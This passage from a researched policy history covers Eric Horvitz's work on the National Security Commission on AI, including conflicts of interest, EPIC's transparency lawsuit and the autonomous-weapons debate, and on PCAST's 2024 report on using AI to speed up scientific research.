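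WIRED asked the technology companies about conflicts of interest and found that their answers largely ignored the question. Horvitz said he found all the commissioners, "no matter their affiliation, to be deeply committed to the mission." This defends his colleagues' motives, but Whittaker's criticism was about their interests, and a sincere person can still have a conflict of interest. On consultation, Horvitz and his co-authors did write that academics, civil society, industry and federal agencies had given feedback on the Key Considerations.

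Abstaining is a more direct remedy. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 is about preparing the Defense Department for AI. Chapter 11 calls for much more research money and for a national research infrastructure, which became the plan for a National AI Research Resource. Both chapters' proposals would probably require a lot of computing power, which Microsoft and Google sell. Amazon and Oracle sell it too, but VentureBeat did not mention abstentions by Jassy or Catz.

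The official accounts are less specific. The Commission's press release, published by Datanami as *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), described the vote on March 1, 2021, as unanimous. Horvitz and his co-authors also wrote that all 15 commissioners approved the report, and did not mention abstentions. Both versions can be true if the two men voted for the report as a whole but abstained on two chapters. However, the evidence for the abstentions is VentureBeat's report, not the Commission's minutes.

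Even if the report is right that Horvitz abstained at the end, he could still have influenced those chapters. Emails that NSCAI (2020) released show that he was in a working group on AI research with Schmidt and Moore in the spring of 2019. The draft agenda for its first meeting included a 20-year research plan from a computing consortium and the AAAI, a society he had once led, as well as an analysis of the Pentagon's research spending. These are close to the subjects of chapters 11 and 2. The emails are mostly about scheduling and paperwork and don't show what he argued for.

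### EPIC's lawsuit

The public can read those emails because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, went to court. In its first year, the Commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. EPIC asked for records and access in February and September 2019, and sued on September 27.

Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the Commission was a federal agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The Commission then argued that it could not also be an advisory committee, which would have to open its meetings. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020. He reasoned that the two laws complement each other, because the Freedom of Information Act makes a body release past records on request and the advisory committee law makes it document its work as it goes along. He ordered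 the Commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that the commissioners unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before them. In the preface to its final report, the commission cited its five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released records as evidence of its commitment to transparency, but it did not mention the lawsuit. Beyond releasing records on request, the commission also posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment.

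At an open meeting in October 2020, commissioners disagreed about whether to address adversaries' potential use of AI for propaganda and psychological operations. Some thought the problem might be too big for the Commission to take on, but Horvitz called it one of the key issues of our time, according to Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020). He returned to the subject of fabricated media before the Senate two years later.

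EPIC obtained the commissioners' ethics forms, but the details were blacked out. Outsiders therefore could not check which financial interests each member had declared, or whether the reported abstentions covered all of those interests.

### Legal limits and autonomous weapons

EPIC also objected to the Commission's advice. It had urged the Commission to propose binding limits on government use of AI, and warned that it "cannot simply kick the can down the road." The final report included several safeguards that EPIC supported, among them mandatory risk assessments, independent auditing and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. But the Commission's only recommendation on legal limits was that another task force study the question and propose legislation.

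John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, said this passed part of the Commission's own job to "the next advisory body." In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021), he linked the omission to the Commission's membership. Companies also support fairness and transparency, he said, but people disagree about what those words mean, so the Commission needed more members who would argue for strong limits. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted civil rights protections in place before intelligence agencies and the military deployed AI widely.

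The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had made a related criticism of an earlier draft in *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*. It complained that the words "privacy," "fairness" and "transparency" appeared often, but without specific recommendations to put them into practice. That is unfair to the Key Considerations, which consist largely of such practices. EPIC's objection is harder to answer, because an agency can document its threshold, test its system and keep good logs while using AI for something the law ought to forbid. Horvitz's group did ask agencies to prohibit unacceptable outcomes, but it left each agency to draw up its own list.

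Autonomous weapons divided people in a similar way, and EPIC criticized the Commission for not endorsing a ban. The Commission mainly argued that if China and Russia ignored a treaty, it would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. Yet the Commission was willing to seek promises from the same two governments about nuclear weapons. This may be because no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so each has its own motive to keep such a promise, whereas a country that broke a ban on autonomous weapons might gain an advantage in battle. That makes a ban harder to enforce, but it doesn't show that the weapons are safe or that standards alone would control them.

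## The AI work of President Biden's science council

In April 2024 the Council published its main report on AI, which Horvitz and nine other members had prepared. It was about using AI in scientific research, a much narrower subject than the one the group had started with.

In April 2023, Biden met privately with the Council (PCAST) to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). The next month, the Council formed a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the group. Horvitz was one of its seven other members.

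In the White House's *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023), the group asked the public five questions, all about the danger that AI-generated material would deceive people or drown out their voices. Horvitz had discussed this danger with senators a year earlier. The Council also heard from outside experts at a public meeting in May 2023, with one panel on AI in science and another on AI's effects on society.

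In September 2023 Biden told the Council that he would take executive action on AI that fall, according to KTVU's *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit*. He signed the order on October 30, and in it he asked the Council to report on AI's potential role "in research aimed at tackling major societal and global challenges." He gave other agencies the questions about national security, jobs and the authenticity of images and video, so the working group's original subject went to them.

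John Banovetz of the manufacturer 3M joined the group, bringing it to ten members. The full Council approved the report unanimously on April 23, 2024, and released it six days later, as the White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024) announced.

### How AI can speed up research

PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) covers seven areas of science. One is the search for new materials, such as superconductors, which carry electricity with little or no loss. Scientists have never been able to design a superconductor from theory, so they have found them by making and testing large numbers of materials, which is slow and expensive.

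A model trained on known materials can predict which new ones would be stable and what properties they would have. Researchers then make only the most promising ones. In one project, company researchers used AI to design millions of materials, and nearly half a million of them looked stable enough to try growing in a laboratory.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 of a million possible materials have the property a laboratory wants, and that the laboratory can test 100 materials a year. A model picks out 80 of the 100 suitable materials, but it also wrongly picks 1% of the rest.

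| | Choosing at random | Choosing from the model's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Materials to choose from | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |
| Materials with the property | 100 | 80 |
| Average tests per success | 10,000 | 126 |
| Average time per success | 100 years | About 15 months |

More than 99% of the model's picks are wrong, but using it still saves almost a century. Researchers still have to find out in the laboratory which picks are right.

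It is uncertain how well this works for superconductors, and Greene, who led the working group, was one of the doubters. At the April 2024 meeting, she said that nobody in her own field, correlated electron materials, believed that the discoveries of Google's DeepMind would help identify new ones. Her remark is in the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024). Tao agreed that laboratory experiments are the final test.

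In the Council's climate example, the AI replaces calculations instead of experiments. A conventional model divides the Earth into a grid and calculates conditions in each square, one time step after another. The National Weather Service's global model has squares about 13 kilometers wide. A newer Energy Department model can use 3-kilometer squares, but it needs weeks on a supercomputer to simulate one possible version of the next ten years.

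In a method called downscaling, researchers train an AI system on local weather and climate data. The system then adds local detail to a coarse simulation, down to a kilometer or less, thousands of times faster than a conventional model. Researchers can therefore simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures instead of a few, which matters most for rare disasters. If a storm has a 1% chance of happening, there is about a 95% chance that it won't appear in any of five simulations, but it will appear in about ten of 1,000.

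Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and NVIDIA told the Council that her team's AI weather model was about 45,000 times faster than existing models, according to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023).

The Council acknowledged that AI forecasts still needed conventional models to supply their starting conditions, and it wanted scientists to keep checking the faster AI models against the conventional ones. But it also predicted that extreme weather catching people off guard would become "a thing of the past." That prediction is too optimistic, because a system trained on past weather may do badly in unprecedented conditions, and a town may get a good forecast but lack the money to act on it.

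### The five recommendations

The Council made five recommendations:

1. **Share AI resources more widely**, above all by fully funding the National AI Research Resource, a shared federal supply of computing power, data and tools. Companies owned most of the largest models, so other researchers could not easily check results that depended on them. The Council also feared an "AI monoculture," in which science relies on very few providers or designs.
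2. **Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data.** Declassified satellite data could help predict wildfires, for example, and anonymized health records could help improve patient safety. Agencies can protect people's identities by adding random noise or by releasing artificial data derived from the real records. The Council admitted that no technique guarantees complete privacy.
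3. **Support research that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories.** The Council wanted agencies to be more flexible about whom they fund. It also wanted partners to settle who owns the results at the outset, and to make sure that a company's commercial incentives fit the project's public goals.
4. **Plan for responsible use from the start of a project.** Agencies should ask scientists for plans, and should keep funding research on how to measure a model's accuracy, fairness and reliability.
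5. **Try new ways of combining AI with human researchers.** The goal should be good science, not as much automation as possible. Funders, universities and journals may also need to give more credit for work such as preparing a high-quality dataset.

The responsible AI use plan would affect individual scientists most directly. A grant applicant would have to assess the risks of using AI in the project, such as bias, leaks of sensitive information, results that others can't reproduce, and harmful applications. The applicant would then explain how the team would reduce those risks and who would supervise any automated step. Separately, the Council wanted applicants to document every AI tool that would generate or process their data.

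For example, a team that wanted to search for antibiotics with an automated laboratory might have to explain how it would avoid designing toxins, who would approve each round of experiments, and which version of the model it would use. To limit the paperwork, agencies would provide a list of major risks and examples of how to handle them.

Like the Commission's Key Considerations, this proposal relies on people writing down their choices in advance. The Council did not explain who would check that scientists followed their plans. Greene told the April meeting that agencies should require the plans, but the report asks agencies only to "consider" doing so. *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) keeps that wording.

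### The National AI Research Resource

The Commission proposed this shared resource, and Congress provided for a task force to plan it. In January 2023 the task force estimated that the resource would need about $500 million a year in federal money for six years, or roughly $3 billion. In July, senators introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish it.

The National Science Foundation started a small pilot, planned to last two years, on January 24, 2024. Tao told the Council that the pilot relied on donated resources. On May 6 the White House held an event to mark both the pilot's first release of computing power to researchers and the Council's report, according to WKNO's *NAIRR PCAST Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024).

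When the Council reported, Congress had still not appropriated any money specifically for the resource. The Council wanted it expanded quickly to the size the task force had planned, and noted that Britain was spending £300 million on a similar project. William Dally, the chief scientist of NVIDIA and a member of the working group, called immediate funding critical and said that India was investing $1.2 billion. MeriTalk reported that many members of the Council singled out the pilot for praise.

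Even $500 million a year would not let universities match the largest companies, since American industry was already investing tens of billions of dollars in AI research. The Council saw more promise in using the resource to develop smaller models that are still good enough for many kinds of research.

Four of the ten people in the working group came from Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD and Google Cloud, which sell the chips or computing services that such a resource needs. The recommendation could benefit these companies, but it was also meant to make researchers less dependent on a few companies. Horvitz reportedly abstained from the Commission's chapter on a similar proposal, but the Council's minutes contain no mention of an abstention.

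The Trump administration supported the idea in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a lean, lasting organization to run the resource. The plan stated a policy but did not provide the $500 million a year that the task force had requested.

### What Horvitz contributed

Greene and Tao presented the report to the Council, and McKenzie and MeriTalk both quoted Tao. The report lists Horvitz as a member of the working group but does not identify who wrote each part.

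The footnotes cite the 2014 study of hospital readmissions that Horvitz co-wrote, and his 2023 paper with Abigail Sellen on what designers of AI assistants can learn from aviation. He may therefore have worked on the passages about medicine and teamwork between people and AI, although a colleague could have added the references. Eight years after he told senators how hospitals could use predictions like those in the readmissions study, the Council found that their adoption had been "modest."

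The minutes are better evidence, because they record what Horvitz said in the discussion before the vote:

- He said the first wave of AI tools was reducing clinicians' administrative work, which gave them more time with patients.
- He said scientists must take responsibility for using AI well and looking for possible harms, whether or not a model is open source.
- He expected the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to weigh in on new tools for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous organism.
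- He explained that the National AI Research Resource pilot gave priority to regions with little computing power, and that its first call for proposals was about fairness, bias, safety and reliability.
- He suggested using AI to find groups of people whom a dataset leaves out.

Horvitz also wanted the developers of AI models to ask scientists what they need. He said scientific work requires "well-calibrated confidence" and a record of where information came from. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A scientist can then decide which answers to test first. This use of confidence is close to Horvitz's research on decisions under uncertainty and to the Commission's idea of justified confidence.

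None of these remarks departed from the report, and the minutes record no argument between Horvitz and other members.

### What the report left out

Biden's order kept critical infrastructure, education and criminal justice out of the report, along with national security and jobs. The Council also did not discuss whether people could lose control of very advanced AI. A year before the report, the May 2023 forum post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* noted that the group's request for ideas did not seem to be specifically about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

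The limits of the assignment explain much of this, but the assignment did cover the misuse of AI in science. The Council warned that people could create biological threats with AI-designed proteins, by accident or on purpose, and it called for screening, monitoring and a quick response. Yet its five recommendations include no specific measure against such threats, beyond asking grant applicants to consider harmful uses.

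PCAST's assignment also covered the automation of research. The council thought fully replacing people with generative AI was still largely in "the far future," and expected human scientists to keep directing research. It described the AI tools of 2024 as "quite weak" at true creativity, analysis and high-level strategic thinking.

Tao's field, mathematics, has moved faster than that suggested. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). Progress may be slower in medicine or materials science, where researchers must test ideas with experiments.

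### After January 2025

The Council last met on January 10, 2025. Horvitz and the other members then signed a closing letter to Biden, PCAST's *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025). They wrote that the government had acted on their advice about semiconductors and biomanufacturing. They said that the Department of Homeland Security and industry leaders were pursuing the goals in their report on cyber-physical resilience, which means keeping computer-controlled systems such as power grids working. They did not claim similar progress on the AI report, though agencies had had less than nine months to act on it.

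The members also complained that Congress had not supported Biden's recent budget requests for research. They argued that corporate research would not keep thriving without public investment to match. Horvitz made a similar argument in his own name in 2026.

Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, according to *PCAST*, an online history of the working group. Three days later he ended the Council. The report was only advice, so there was nothing to repeal, and agencies could still ask for responsible AI use plans. But Biden, who had requested the report, had left office, and its authors no longer had an official position from which to press for it.

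Trump's new council now advises the president on science and technology, including AI. Under his order, its co-chairs are the president's science adviser and a special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Biden's council had no co-chair specifically for AI.
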